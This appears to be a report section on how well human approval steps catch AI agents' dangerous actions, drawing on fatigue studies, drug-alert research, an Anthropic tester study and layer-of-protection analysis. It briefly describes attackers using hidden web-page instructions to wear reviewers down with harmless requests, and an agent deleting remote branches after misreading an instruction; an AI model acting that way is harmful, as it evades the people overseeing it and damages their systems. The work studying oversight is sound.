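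Reviewers can also err in the opposite direction. "Algorithm aversion" is the tendency to disregard a machine's advice after seeing it make mistakes, even when the advice is better than one's own judgement. A reviewer with this tendency might refuse many sound proposals.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, studied how people use AI advice in an online fact-checking experiment. Participants judged whether statements were true or false, and some saw an estimate from the AI model GPT-4o of the probability that each statement was true. The estimates were calibrated, which means that among the statements given a 95 per cent probability, for example, about 95 per cent really were true. If x is the AI's estimate, anybody who simply follows the AI will be right with probability:

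accuracy from following the AI = the larger of x and 1 − x

When the AI's estimate is 0.95 or 0.05, a person who follows it is right 95 per cent of the time. When the AI was this confident, participants who saw its estimate were right significantly less often than the AI alone. They moved too little towards its answer. Agarwal and colleagues attribute at least 7.7 per cent of the participants' wrong answers to mistakes in combining the AI's estimate with their own judgement.

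Almost all of this under-response came from people's overconfidence in their own information, while their trust in the AI was about right. Radiologists in Agarwal's earlier experiment, published in 2023, also gave AI predictions too little weight, but that paper's explanation was that they had too little confidence in the AI. A record of the AI's past accuracy might help radiologists who underrate it, but would do little for fact-checkers who are overconfident in their own information.

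The fact-checkers also put in less effort when the AI was confident, much as research on complacency would predict, but this had only a small effect on the quality of their own information. A person can therefore check less because the AI seems sure and still give its answer too little weight.

One simple explanation fits both this result and that of the Greek teachers, who followed wrong advice too much: people settle somewhere between their own view and the machine's. A teacher who thinks an exercise deserves 8 and sees that the machine gave it 5 might write 6.5, which corrects the error too little. A fact-checker who is undecided about a statement and sees an estimate of 95 per cent might settle on 75, which follows good advice too little. An approver can't compromise in this way, because she must either accept or reject the deletion. Her decision will depend on how strong her own evidence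 is and how easily she can say no.

The fact-checking results also show why accuracy is a poor measure of a safeguard. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 deletions, of which 50 are harmful. A reviewer who approves everything is right 95 per cent of the time but has a miss rate of 100 per cent. A second reviewer rejects 20 of the harmful deletions and 60 of the harmless ones. She is right 91 per cent of the time (910 of 1,000), which is worse by the standard of the fact-checking experiment. But her miss rate is 60 per cent, and if a harmful deletion costs $10,000 and a needless refusal costs $10, she has saved $200,000 at a cost of $600. Low trust in the AI can therefore be useful when a wrong approval costs far more than a wrong refusal, though it is a fault when all mistakes cost the same.

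Reviewers also become less useful as the AI improves, unless they know something it doesn't. In an August 2026 revision of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues estimated that if the much newer GPT-5.6 Sol replaced GPT-4o, the best arrangement would still send some statements to people but would be only negligibly more accurate than leaving every decision to the AI.

### Child-welfare workers who overrode wrong scores

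The most encouraging evidence comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide whether to "screen in" a call, meaning send it for investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each case from 1 to 20 for risk to the children. If the score for a child's risk of being placed in care outside the home reached 18, the tool labelled the case a mandatory screen-in, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it without an investigation.

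For some time, the tool miscalculated some inputs, often returning zero for families that had a history. Most of the scores shown were correct or nearly so, but some were far off. De-Arteaga and colleagues later calculated the scores the tool should have shown and compared them with what the workers did, using data up to December 2017.

The workers took some account of the tool. Before it arrived, they had screened in 58 per cent of the cases it would have labelled mandatory, and afterwards they screened in 71 per cent. But they did not follow it blindly. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60 per cent of those whose true score was higher, compared with about 30 per cent of the rest. When a case should have carried the mandatory label, the displayed score made little difference to how likely they were to screen it in, even when it was more than 12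 points too low.

These choices also matched what investigators found. Among investigated families in the same band of displayed scores, the agency opened a case for more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15 per cent of the others.

Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. They screened in (sent for investigation) 66 per cent of all cases that the tool labelled mandatory, and 57 per cent of those it labelled mandatory by mistake. The rate was lower for mistaken labels even though overriding one required a supervisor. Some of those investigations may have been justified, because the score is only one consideration and a mislabelled case could still be worrying. The 57 per cent is therefore not a miss rate, but it is too high for the study to prove that people catch most errors.

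The workers could also have compensated for a wrong score without realising that it was wrong. A worker who hears a caller describe serious neglect will tend to screen in the case whatever score the tool shows, and the correct score for a serious case tends to be high. De-Arteaga and colleagues report no evidence that the workers found the fault itself, and suggest that the workers might have noticed it if the tool had displayed its inputs. A faulty system can therefore keep running even when reviewers decide individual cases well, which is a problem for anyone who relies on them to report defects.

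The study examined real decisions after they were made, so it can't establish why the workers did well. De-Arteaga and colleagues think the main reason was access to other information. The workers had the call itself, which the score did not take into account. They could also check the county's records, which still had the correct values for the figures the tool had miscalculated. And they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, so they knew how to read the records without it. New staff who had only worked with a score might have done worse.

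### What a reviewer must know to catch an error

The child-welfare workers' main advantage was information that the AI lacked. Suppose the administrator has no such information, and a request for a harmful deletion looks exactly like a request for a harmless one. If she approves 98 per cent of the harmless requests, she will also approve 98 per cent of the harmful ones, however intelligent or careful she is. Her miss rate therefore equals her approval rate. She can lower it by refusing more often, but then she will refuse harmless requests at the same rate as harmful ones.

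To do better than this, she needs information that differs between the two cases. She may know that the finance department still uses its exports from 2019, which isn't recorded anywhere on the server. She may be able to open the folder herself or ask the person who owns it. Rereading the agent's summary adds little, because if the agent misread the files, the mistake will probably appear in the summary too. Similarly, if the agent judged the files unused from a faulty access log, checking that log will seem to confirm the agent's judgment.

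The Greek teachers had a list of the correct answers and still left much of the error in place, which shows that relevant information isn't always enough. A reviewer must also be able to interpret the evidence, have time to look at it, and be willing to act on it. An agent's reviewer should be more reliable on questions of present fact, provided she checks them, than on forecasts. She can look up whether a folder contains current contracts, but she has to predict whether anybody will need an old folder next year, and De-Arteaga and colleagues note that people tend to predict less well than statistical models.

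To estimate how often a reviewer will miss an AI's errors, one can first sort the possible errors by what she would need to know to catch them. If she has no independent way to detect an error, she will probably approve it about as often as she approves the agent's proposals in general, which is most of the time if the agent is useful. She could miss a much smaller share of the errors that contradict something she knows or routinely checks. A single average hides this difference, and the dangerous errors may all be ones she has no independent way to detect.

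The organisation can then test its estimate by planting harmful proposals among the real ones, in a setting where approving them does no damage. A small test gives only a rough estimate. If reviewers stop 18 of 20 planted proposals, the observed miss rate is 10 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 1 to 32 per cent. The planted errors also have to resemble the mistakes the agent makes. A request to delete the entire server is easy to refuse, and a high score on such requests is very little evidence that reviewers would stop the agent from deleting an archive folder that happens to contain the only copy of last year's accounts.

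## Estimating what repeated approval requests do to a reviewer

Approval fatigue is the decline in a person's scrutiny as they answer many approval requests. An administrator who considers one deletion request carefully may barely glance at the two-hundredth of the day before approving it. Scrutiny falls because people get used to the prompts, dangerous requests are rare, and careful review takes time from other work. A miss rate measured on a handful of requests will therefore tend to underestimate the rate for someone who answers them all day.

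### Habit and the cost of interruption

Habituation is the weakening of a person's response to something that keeps happening without consequence. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, participants said they became less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts, and sometimes skipped the review when they were short of time. These self-reports can't establish how many dangerous actions got through, but they do suggest that a long run of approvals is weak evidence of trust. If a program stops asking for approval after such a run, it may be relying only on the reviewer's habit of approving.

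Attackers can exploit the habit too. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Google DeepMind, in its work on attacks against agents, anticipates that some will deliberately induce approval fatigue. An attacker who can influence an agent, for example through a web page it reads, might get it to make fifty harmless requests before the harmful one.

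Even without an attacker, careful review takes a lot of time. Suppose the administrator receives 200 requests a day and needs 30 seconds to check each one properly. She would spend 100 minutes a day checking, but less than seven if she gave each request two seconds. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, she meets about one per working week, so she spends more than eight hours on careful checking for each dangerous request and on most days sees no benefit from it.

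Many people respond by switching the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and users' files, and finds that user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user's settings approved actions automatically. Some of these users had turned on a "YOLO mode" that allows everything, and accepted the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 of the 105, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files, so even an attentive user might not have known what to refuse. The counts don't show how risky it is to turn the prompts off, since people seldom file a report when nothing goes wrong.

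### Why people miss what they rarely see

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported in 2005 that people searching through images miss more targets when targets are rare. In a typical experiment, a participant looks at a series of images and says whether each contains a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes later experiments in which miss rates rose from 10 per cent to 30 or 40 per cent when researchers made targets rarer and changed nothing else.

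Rarity could make people worse at telling targets from other things, or it could make them more reluctant to say that they have found one. Signal detection theory separates the two with a pair of measures. Applied to an approval step, a "hit" is the refusal of a dangerous request and a "false alarm" is the refusal of a harmless one. The measures are then:

sensitivity = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

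criterion = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. Suppose the administrator at first refuses 84 per cent of dangerous requests and 16 per cent of harmless ones, which gives a sensitivity of 2 and a criterion of 0. After some weeks she refuses 50 per cent of the dangerous requests and 2.3 per cent of the harmless ones. Her sensitivity is still 2, so she can tell dangerous requests from harmless ones as well as before. But her criterion has risen to 1, so she now needs more evidence before she refuses, and her miss rate has risen from 16 to 50 per cent.

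Caruso and colleagues pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that when targets were rare, people's criterion rose by about 1.8 standard deviations on average, while their sensitivity did not change significantly. The shift was not reliably smaller in professional searchers than in novices. The true average may be lower, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts.

The shift was also larger when participants learned after every image whether they had been right. Caruso and colleagues think people learn to expect nothing when they are constantly told that nothing was there. An approver gets a rough version of this feedback, because after nearly every approval the work continues and nothing breaks. Without feedback, the effect can disappear, and in some classification tasks it reverses, so that people see the rare category too often. We therefore can't infer the size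 of an approver's shift directly from these experiments, which also used images rather than commands.

A newer experiment suggests a different explanation. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people look for a coloured letter T among Ls, with a T present in either 10 or 50 per cent of the displays. After a quarter of the displays, they asked whether the participant had been thinking about something else. Accuracy fell when people's minds wandered, and in most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the rare-target effect. The two explanations may overlap, since someone who answers "nothing there" without really looking will have fewer hits and fewer false alarms, as would someone with a higher criterion. The difference still matters to an employer, because a reviewer who has become too reluctant to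 refuse might respond to a reminder about the consequences of a wrong approval, while one whose mind has wandered may not take the reminder in.

The effect also occurs in ordinary professional work. *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases* describes a study in which researchers added 50 cases with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening workflow over nine months. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half the cases had cancer. Radiologists missed 30 per cent of the cancers in clinical work and 12 per cent of the same cancers in the session. The images were identical, though the two settings differed in more than the rarity of cancer, such as in the pressures of a working day.

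The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a mobile game about airport screening found 92 per cent of the illegal items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. The items differed, so rarity may not account for the whole gap. Approvers could still miss the rarest dangers in the same way. Harmful requests might make up 1 per cent of all requests, but commands that overwrite the only backup might make up only 0.01 per cent.

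At the earlier costs of $10,000 for a harmful deletion and $10 for a needless refusal, the administrator should refuse any request with more than about a 1-in-1,000 chance of being harmful (10 ÷ 10,010). A reviewer who adjusts only to how rare harmful requests are will approve many requests whose chance of harm is well above that threshold.

### How often clinicians override drug alerts

Doctors have been clicking through software prompts for decades. Prescribing software warns them when two drugs may interact dangerously, and they can usually override the warning. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, reviewed 44 studies and calculated a pooled override rate of 79.8 per cent, with rates in individual studies ranging from 55.4 to 95.7 per cent.

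But an override can be correct, for example when the doctor knows that the patient has taken both drugs safely for years. Across the studies in the review, the share of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2 per cent to more than 90 per cent, so the pooled figure is a poor guide to how many dangerous prescriptions went ahead. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates in a group of primary care practices, and judged 68.2 per cent of the overrides appropriate. The rest put patients at risk of problems such as a sharp fall in blood pressure.

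A high override rate can also occur without inattention. At the hospital in *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*, doctors who wanted to override an alert had to discuss the interaction with a pharmacist and get a password that changed daily. They still overrode 65.3 per cent of the alerts, and are unlikely to have done so by reflex, given the required discussion.

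Clinicians override repeated alerts more often than first-time ones, Pharmaceutical Press reports. This is better evidence of habituation, although a doctor who has already considered a warning has good reason to dismiss it the second time. Melissa Baysari, who studies these alerts, suggests in Australian Pharmacist's *Are pop-ups doing more harm than good?* that overriding becomes a "habitual response" that lets clinicians get through their work.

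The problem is probably harder for an AI agent's approval step. A drug alert appears only when the software has found a possible danger, but many approval prompts appear for every action of a certain type, dangerous or not. Danger is therefore likely to be rarer among approval prompts, and both careful and careless reviewers are likely to say yes more often than doctors do.

### The test with 1,053 paid testers

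Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports a direct measurement of how well people catch dangerous commands in approval prompts. It also announces that an automatic check would replace most permission prompts in Claude Code, the company's programming agent.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what it presented as a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment where the agent asked for permission in the usual way. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

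The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions (13.6 per cent), a miss rate of about 86 per cent. The automatic check, in which an AI model judges each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent). It blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and allowed six that testers refused.

The share of dangerous commands that testers refused also fell as sessions went on, from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The automatic check's rate stayed flat.

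The fall from 17 to 5 per cent is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue within the session can't explain most of the misses, because even early on testers approved about five in every six dangerous commands. They may have brought a habit of approving requests from previous work, failed to understand the commands, or not cared much what happened in a test environment. This evidence suggests that if an organisation cut its prompts to a handful per session, its reviewers would catch more dangerous commands but still miss most of them.

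The size of the fall is uncertain as well. Anthropic doesn't report how many testers had seen 50 prompts when the dangerous one appeared, or whether the vendor chose that moment at random. Testers who click quickly get through more prompts. If they made up most of the group that saw the dangerous prompt late, part of the difference reflects who was in that group rather than the effect of seeing 50 prompts.

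### How the design could bias the result

The testers knew they were being evaluated. Accountability tends to reduce over-reliance on machines, so 13.6 per cent may be too high for ordinary work. But the testers probably assumed that the evaluation was of their code. They may have concentrated on the code and hurried through the prompts, which would make the figure too low.

The participants did not know which behaviour the study measured. If they had known, they would have watched for the planted command, which would have inflated the detection rate. They are therefore reasonably representative of developers who regard prompts as an interruption, but less so of someone whose whole job is to review an agent's actions and who knows what to look for. The study may well understate what such a reviewer would catch. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production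 systems, which real customers use.

The testers probably scored lower than they would have on their own projects. They had nothing of their own to lose and could reasonably think that a destructive command in a throwaway environment would hurt nobody. They also lacked the kind of private knowledge that helped the child-welfare workers in Allegheny County. A developer on her own project would know, for example, which database holds the customers' orders.

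The commands were clearly dangerous, which could bias the results in the opposite direction by making both the reviewers and the automatic check look more reliable than they are. An agent's real mistakes often look like sensible steps, and both might miss more of those. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example from the company's internal log, in which an agent misread an instruction and deleted remote branches (separate lines of work in a shared code repository).

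Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the comparison, since it was about to make the automatic check the default. The software developer Simon Willison accepts that the check is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that it would still have let through 11 per cent of the harmful actions.

These biases don't all point in the same direction, so the 13.6 per cent catch rate can't be assumed to hold in other workplaces. But they would have to be very large for the approval step to be an effective safeguard. Even if developers working on their own projects caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still approve about 59 per cent of them.

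### A short session in which danger was common

People did much better in an experiment with fewer requests, a larger share of which should have been denied. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people from outside the software industry to supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of emails and travel. One group of 34 had to allow or deny each of 18 actions. Seven of these, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond the task, and the group blocked 59.6 per cent of them.

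This is over four times the rate in Anthropic's study, and several differences between the studies could explain why. More than a third of the requests deserved refusal, the decisions took less than two and a half minutes in total, and each prompt described the action in plain language, including any recipient or amount. The actions were also milder, so an approval wasn't always a lapse. Participants approved 88 per cent of the requests to make an unnecessary call to the airport, perhaps because some of them liked the idea, but only 21 per cent of those to post publicly that the user was travelling.

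Yan's other two groups suggest that the number of prompts isn't the whole problem. In one group, a model handled some of the actions automatically, and in the other, rules that the participants had written did so. Participants answered only 10 or 11 prompts on average instead of 18, yet they blocked about 54 per cent of the unrequested actions in the first group and 40 per cent in the second. The experiment shows that people can receive fewer requests and still scrutinise them no better. It doesn't show that relief from hundreds of prompts would be useless, because 18 prompts are too few to tire anybody.

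### What Claude Code's users do with their prompts

Anthropic's announcement also includes figures from real use. Users approve 97 per cent of the permission prompts in Claude Code, up from 93 per cent in the company's earlier article, but they reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents for approval.

Users therefore don't accept everything an agent asks them to approve. Anthropic interprets the contrast as a sign that they scrutinise plans more closely, which is plausible, since a plan arrives at a natural pause and describes the work in ordinary sentences. But the two rates measure different things. A user can reject a safe plan because she prefers another approach, and such preferences have little bearing on whether she lets the agent run the tests.

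Many users have also arranged to see fewer prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had manually created a rule that lets the agent run certain shell commands without asking. Most of these rules are broad. Anthropic counts 5 per cent who allow any shell command and another 43 per cent who allow programs such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python script can run other commands. 25 per cent of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed.

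In a bypassed session, the approval step has a miss rate of 100 per cent. To measure how well approval protects it, an organisation needs to count these sessions as well as the prompts people answered. Some people who bypass the checks may still supervise the agent by interrupting it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often but also interrupt the agent more often. Interrupting works well on a long task that is slowly going wrong, but it does not help against a single command that erases a folder in a second.

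### Telling careless approval from justified approval

An approval rate of 97 per cent sounds like proof that nobody is reading the prompts, but it isn't. Suppose that a share p of requests is dangerous, that the reviewer misses a share m of those, and that she needlessly refuses a share f of the harmless ones. Then:

approval rate = (1 − p) × (1 − f) + p × m

If one request in 1,000 is dangerous and a reviewer needlessly refuses 3 per cent of the harmless ones, she will approve 96.9 per cent of all requests when she catches every dangerous one and 97.0 per cent when she misses them all. Her approval rate therefore can't show whether she catches dangerous requests. A reviewer who refused only the dangerous requests would approve 99.9 per cent, which is more than Claude Code's users approve.

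Medical researchers have had the same difficulty. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that set out a way to measure alert fatigue. They propose looking for a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline, after allowing for other causes such as a busy season, but nobody has yet validated this method. To apply it to an approval step, somebody would judge a sample of decisions on their merits early on and again months later. A fall in the approval rate alone wouldn't be enough to show fatigue, because the agent might have got worse.

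Ray and colleagues also suggest comparing different types of alert. A person who has stopped reading alerts should dismiss all types at about the same rate. If the administrator approves 97 per cent of requests to run tests and 97 per cent of requests to delete a database, she probably isn't distinguishing between them. If she approves far fewer of the deletions, she is at least reading what kind of request it is. Response times can also help, since nobody reads a twenty-line command in half a second. A slow response is weaker evidence that she read the command, because she may have been doing something else.

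Planted requests give the most direct evidence, but they should be about as rare as real harmful ones. If an organisation puts 20 harmful requests into a batch of 40, its reviewers will soon learn that danger is common and look harder than they do at work, which can hide the effect being tested. Keeping planted requests rare means spreading them thinly over many people and many days. Anthropic's study did something similar by planting one command per session.

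The mammography study suggests, as a second step, showing the same reviewers the same requests later, in a session where half are harmful. A reviewer who catches 85 per cent of the harmful requests in that session but only 20 per cent in daily work can recognise the danger and has stopped looking for it. If she catches 20 per cent in both, either she lacks the knowledge to tell harmful requests from harmless ones or the prompt doesn't show her enough, and sending her fewer prompts won't fix that.

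## Calculating how much protection an approval step gives

How much harm a reviewer prevents depends on her miss rate and on how many dangerous actions the agent proposes. If she misses half of them, an average of one gets through every two years when the agent proposes one a year, and 50 a year when it proposes 100. Chemical engineers combine these two quantities in layer of protection analysis (LOPA), a short calculation that several companies developed in the 1990s to decide whether a plant has enough safeguards against a given accident. The standard textbook, the American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *Layer of Protection Analysis* (2001), presents the method as a middle course between discussing a hazard and fully calculating its risk.

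### Multiplying the layers

An analyst takes one scenario at a time, meaning one cause and one harmful result. She estimates how often the cause occurs and multiplies that frequency by each safeguard's probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that the safeguard fails when the plant needs it:

harmful events per year = causes per year × PFD of layer 1 × PFD of layer 2 × …

The probability of failure on demand for a check on an agent's actions is its miss rate. If a cause occurs ten times a year and two safeguards each fail one time in ten, the harm occurs once every ten years (10 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1 a year). This multiplication is valid only if the safeguards are independent protection layers, meaning that each works whatever caused the event and whether or not the others fail.

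Beedle (2020), in *Calculating yourself into a corner using LOPA*, works through the example of a vessel that can burst and kill somebody if it overfills. It can overfill if its automatic level control fails or an operator makes a mistake while filling it by hand.

| | Level control fails | Operator makes a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Causes per year | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Operator's response to the high-level alarm | 1 | 0.1 |
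| Automatic venting | 1 | 0.1 |
| Relief valve | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Chance that somebody is nearby | 0.1 | 1 |
| Fatal accidents per year | 0.0001 | 0.00002 |

The total is 0.00012 fatal accidents a year. The company's target is one in a million years, so the vessel needs another safeguard.

A safeguard with a 1 in the table gets no credit. Although the operator is equally capable in both cases, the operator's response to the alarm is rated 0.1 after a filling mistake and 1 after the level control fails, because the alarm takes its reading from that same control and may never sound.

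### What a person's response must satisfy

In ordinary layer of protection analysis, the most credit a person's response can receive is 0.1. *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) sets out the requirements for receiving that credit as an independent protection layer (IPL). Bridges and Dowell were also the textbook's principal authors. Here are the requirements for a plant operator, with equivalents for the administrator who approves an agent's deletions.

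| Requirement | Plant operator | Administrator |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Did not cause the event, and gets the alarm from equipment that still works | Did not give the instruction that led to the deletion, and sees the command itself |
| Capability | Is strong enough to close the valve | Can work out what the command would delete, and can refuse it |
| Time | Can finish in about half the time before the accident becomes unavoidable | Has as long as she needs, if the agent waits |
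| Written criteria | Has a guide to when and how to act | Has a list of what to refuse |
| Drills | Practises, as does everyone who covers the shift | Practises on harmful requests, as does everyone who covers for her |
| Validation | Has records of responding correctly at least nine times in ten | Has records of missing no more than one harmful request in ten |
| Audit | Has records that somebody checks after a year and then about every five years | The same |

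A typical approval step meets few of these requirements. Somebody switches on a setting, and the administrator starts answering approval prompts without a list, a drill or a record of how often she is right.

### When the approver gave the instruction

Independence is the hardest requirement to meet, because the person who gives an agent its task is often the person who approves its actions. Suppose the administrator tells the agent to remove exports that nobody uses any more, having forgotten that the finance department still uses those from 2019. The agent proposes deleting them, and she approves because the request matches what she asked for. Her mistaken belief led to the proposal and also kept her from catching the error. A vague instruction can have the same effect. If she asked the agent to delete "old files" without considering how old, she may still not know which files should be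 deleted when the request arrives.

Bridges and colleagues allow no credit in such a case, because whatever caused a person's first error, such as tiredness or missing knowledge, may still be present when the response is due. Bridges (2010), in *LOPA and Human Reliability*, normally also excludes everyone in the same work group, including supervisors, because colleagues quickly come to trust one another. Under that rule, the administrator's colleague at the next desk would earn no credit either. Reviewers from another group could earn it if their group shares no staff with hers, they have an incentive to find mistakes, and records show that they act independently.

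By this standard, even the vessel calculation may overstate the protection. If the operator who made the filling mistake also answers the alarm, the response should not count as protection. The rate of fatal accidents from filling mistakes then rises tenfold to 0.0002 a year, and the total rate rises from 0.00012 to 0.0003.

The administrator can still be independent of other causes. If hidden instructions in a web page lead the agent to propose a deletion, she played no part in causing the proposal, so her approval can count if it meets the other requirements. An organisation therefore has to calculate the number of harmful actions from each cause separately and add the results. Suppose its agents make 20 dangerous proposals a year, and 10 of them follow from the administrator's own instructions. Even if she earned the full 0.1 credit for the other 10, the organisation would have to assume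 that 11 harmful actions go ahead (10 × 1 + 10 × 0.1).

### Time, written criteria and drills

An approval step allows more time for a decision than a plant alarm does, because an agent that needs approval does nothing until it gets an answer, while a reaction keeps heating up as the operator thinks. Bridges and colleagues cite estimates that operators in nuclear control rooms have a 90 per cent chance of making a correct diagnosis with 10 minutes available and a 99 per cent chance with 40. In their table of factors that affect error rates, ample extra time cuts the rate to between a half and a tenth of its normal value.

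A reviewer who spends only two seconds on each request, though, gains little from an agent that would have waited all day. In the same table, a boring task that demands full attention for more than 45 minutes multiplies the error rate by five, which could cancel most or all of the benefit of extra time. A veto window removes that benefit altogether, because the agent goes ahead when the time runs out.

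Written criteria are harder to supply for an approval step than for an alarm. A plant's guide can specify what the operator should do when the level passes a certain mark. An approver is often asked only whether an action is all right, and Bridges and colleagues give no credit for a response that requires somebody to diagnose a novel situation. "Refuse any deletion in the finance folder" would qualify as a criterion, but a program could enforce a rule that clear without the approver.

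Three companies ran drills on operators' responses to 12 alarms, with 5 to 12 tests for each alarm, and nobody failed any of the 98 tests. The results for any single alarm are still weak evidence that operators respond to it reliably, because operators who failed one time in ten would have a 59 per cent chance of passing five tests in a row (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59).

The drills also didn't test whether operators would notice an alarm. The person running each test handed the operator a card that named the alarm, then timed the response, so the drills measured only whether operators knew what to do and could do it in time. For an approver, nearly all the difficulty is in recognising a dangerous request, since refusing it takes only a keystroke. Success in drills like these is therefore no reason to credit an approval step with 0.1.

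### The dispute over crediting people

Some companies give people no credit at all, partly because human error rates are hard to measure. Others give credit with little evidence, as Chambers and Pearson (2011) describe in *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls*. After the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England, British regulators asked fuel storage sites to submit their analyses. Some sites claimed that operators would fail only one time in 1,000, and supported the figure with little more than a table in a published standard. One engineer didn't know where the company's error rates came from, only that it had always used them. Chambers and Pearson, who worked for the safety regulator and its laboratory, add that an operator's reliability can vary from hour to hour and is almost certainly less predictable than a machine's.

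Bridges and colleagues reply that instruments fail too, and that a person can recognise a false alarm where an automatic system would shut the plant down unnecessarily. The chemical company Dow takes a cautious middle position. *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies*, by Stack and Delanoy, describes Dow's 15-minute method for deciding whether a response deserves a single credit of 0.1. The method does not cover stronger claims.

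Beedle worries instead that strict rules make a plant look more dangerous than it is and lead the company to buy equipment it doesn't need. In the vessel example, the strictest and most lenient assumptions give results that differ by a factor of 4,000. Beedle also suggests that the method may be unsuitable where people are both the cause of an accident and the only protection against it, and that closely studying how they do the task may be more useful. That description fits an approval step in which one person gives the instructions and approves the results.

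But more realistic assumptions don't guarantee an accurate answer. In *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA*, Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026) say that the calculations used to license nuclear reactors predicted one meltdown per million years of reactor operation. They count eight meltdowns in about 9,000 reactor-years, roughly 1,000 times the predicted rate. They advise engineers to trust comparisons between safeguards more than the absolute numbers.

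The defensible course is to give an approval step only the credit that measurements support, and none until somebody has measured it. Refusing to credit any approval step ignores good evidence where a site has it. Crediting every approval step with 0.1 is more dangerous, because the organisation may then decide that it needs no other safeguard.

### A worked calculation for two layers

Anthropic's study of 1,053 paid testers measured two layers, human approval and an automatic check, on the same dangerous commands. The company's counts imply that both layers stopped 137 of the commands and that neither stopped 110.

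| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The miss rates follow directly:

testers = 910 ÷ 1,053 = 0.864

automatic check = 116 ÷ 1,053 = 0.110

both together = 110 ÷ 1,053 = 0.104

If the two layers had been independent, their combined miss rate would have been 0.864 × 0.110 = 0.095. The true figure is higher because the testers refused only 5 per cent of the commands that the check allowed (6 of 116), compared with 15 per cent of those it blocked (137 of 937). At their overall rate, they would have refused about 16 of those 116. A likely explanation is that the commands that the check missed also looked harmless to people.

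Suppose that an organisation's agents propose 20 dangerous actions a year, and that its safeguards perform as they did in the study.

| Safeguards | Miss rate | Harmful actions per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 20 |
| Approval step at the testers' rate | 0.864 | 17.3 |
| Automatic check | 0.110 | 2.2 |
| Both | 0.104 | 2.1 |
| Approval step with the 0.1 credit | 0.1 | 2 |

An analyst who assumed the 0.1 credit would expect the approval step to let through 2 harmful actions a year, but it would let through about 17. With both safeguards in place, the estimate would be too low by a similar factor. Multiplying 0.1 by the check's 0.110 gives 0.22 harmful actions a year (20 × 0.1 × 0.110), or one every four or five years, while the measured rate for the pair gives about two a year.

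On its own, the approval step would stop nearly three dangerous actions a year, which may be worth the reviewer's time if each would be expensive. Added after the automatic check, it would stop only one action that the check missed about every nine years (20 × 6 ÷ 1,053 ≈ 0.11 a year). A reviewer could add much more protection with information that the check lacks, but the testers seldom had such information.

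Multiplying the number of demands by the reviewer's miss rate is correct even at 20 demands a year, because she makes a new decision on each request and can miss one and catch the next. But Bridges and colleagues warn that the formula overstates the risk from equipment that faces frequent demands between tests. A device that breaks stays broken until somebody repairs it, so the accident happens about as often as the device breaks, however many demands there are.

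### Why each site needs its own figures

An organisation can't assume that its reviewers will miss 10 per cent of dangerous actions, or 86 per cent. Bridges and colleagues say a major problem is that analysts take values from published lists without confirming them at their own plant. They think any single factor in such a calculation could be about ten times too high or too low.

The share of threats people miss depends heavily on the setting. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) reports on 40,000 plays of a browser game in which people approved or denied a coding agent's commands under time pressure. The average player missed about a third of the threats. At that rate, 20 dangerous proposals a year would lead to about 7 harmful actions instead of 17. But the players knew they were looking for threats, and about 34 per cent of the commands were threats,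 a far higher share than a reviewer would meet at work. Even so, they fell just short of the 0.1 standard on the easiest category, missing 11.7 per cent of the most obviously destructive commands, such as one to erase an entire disk.

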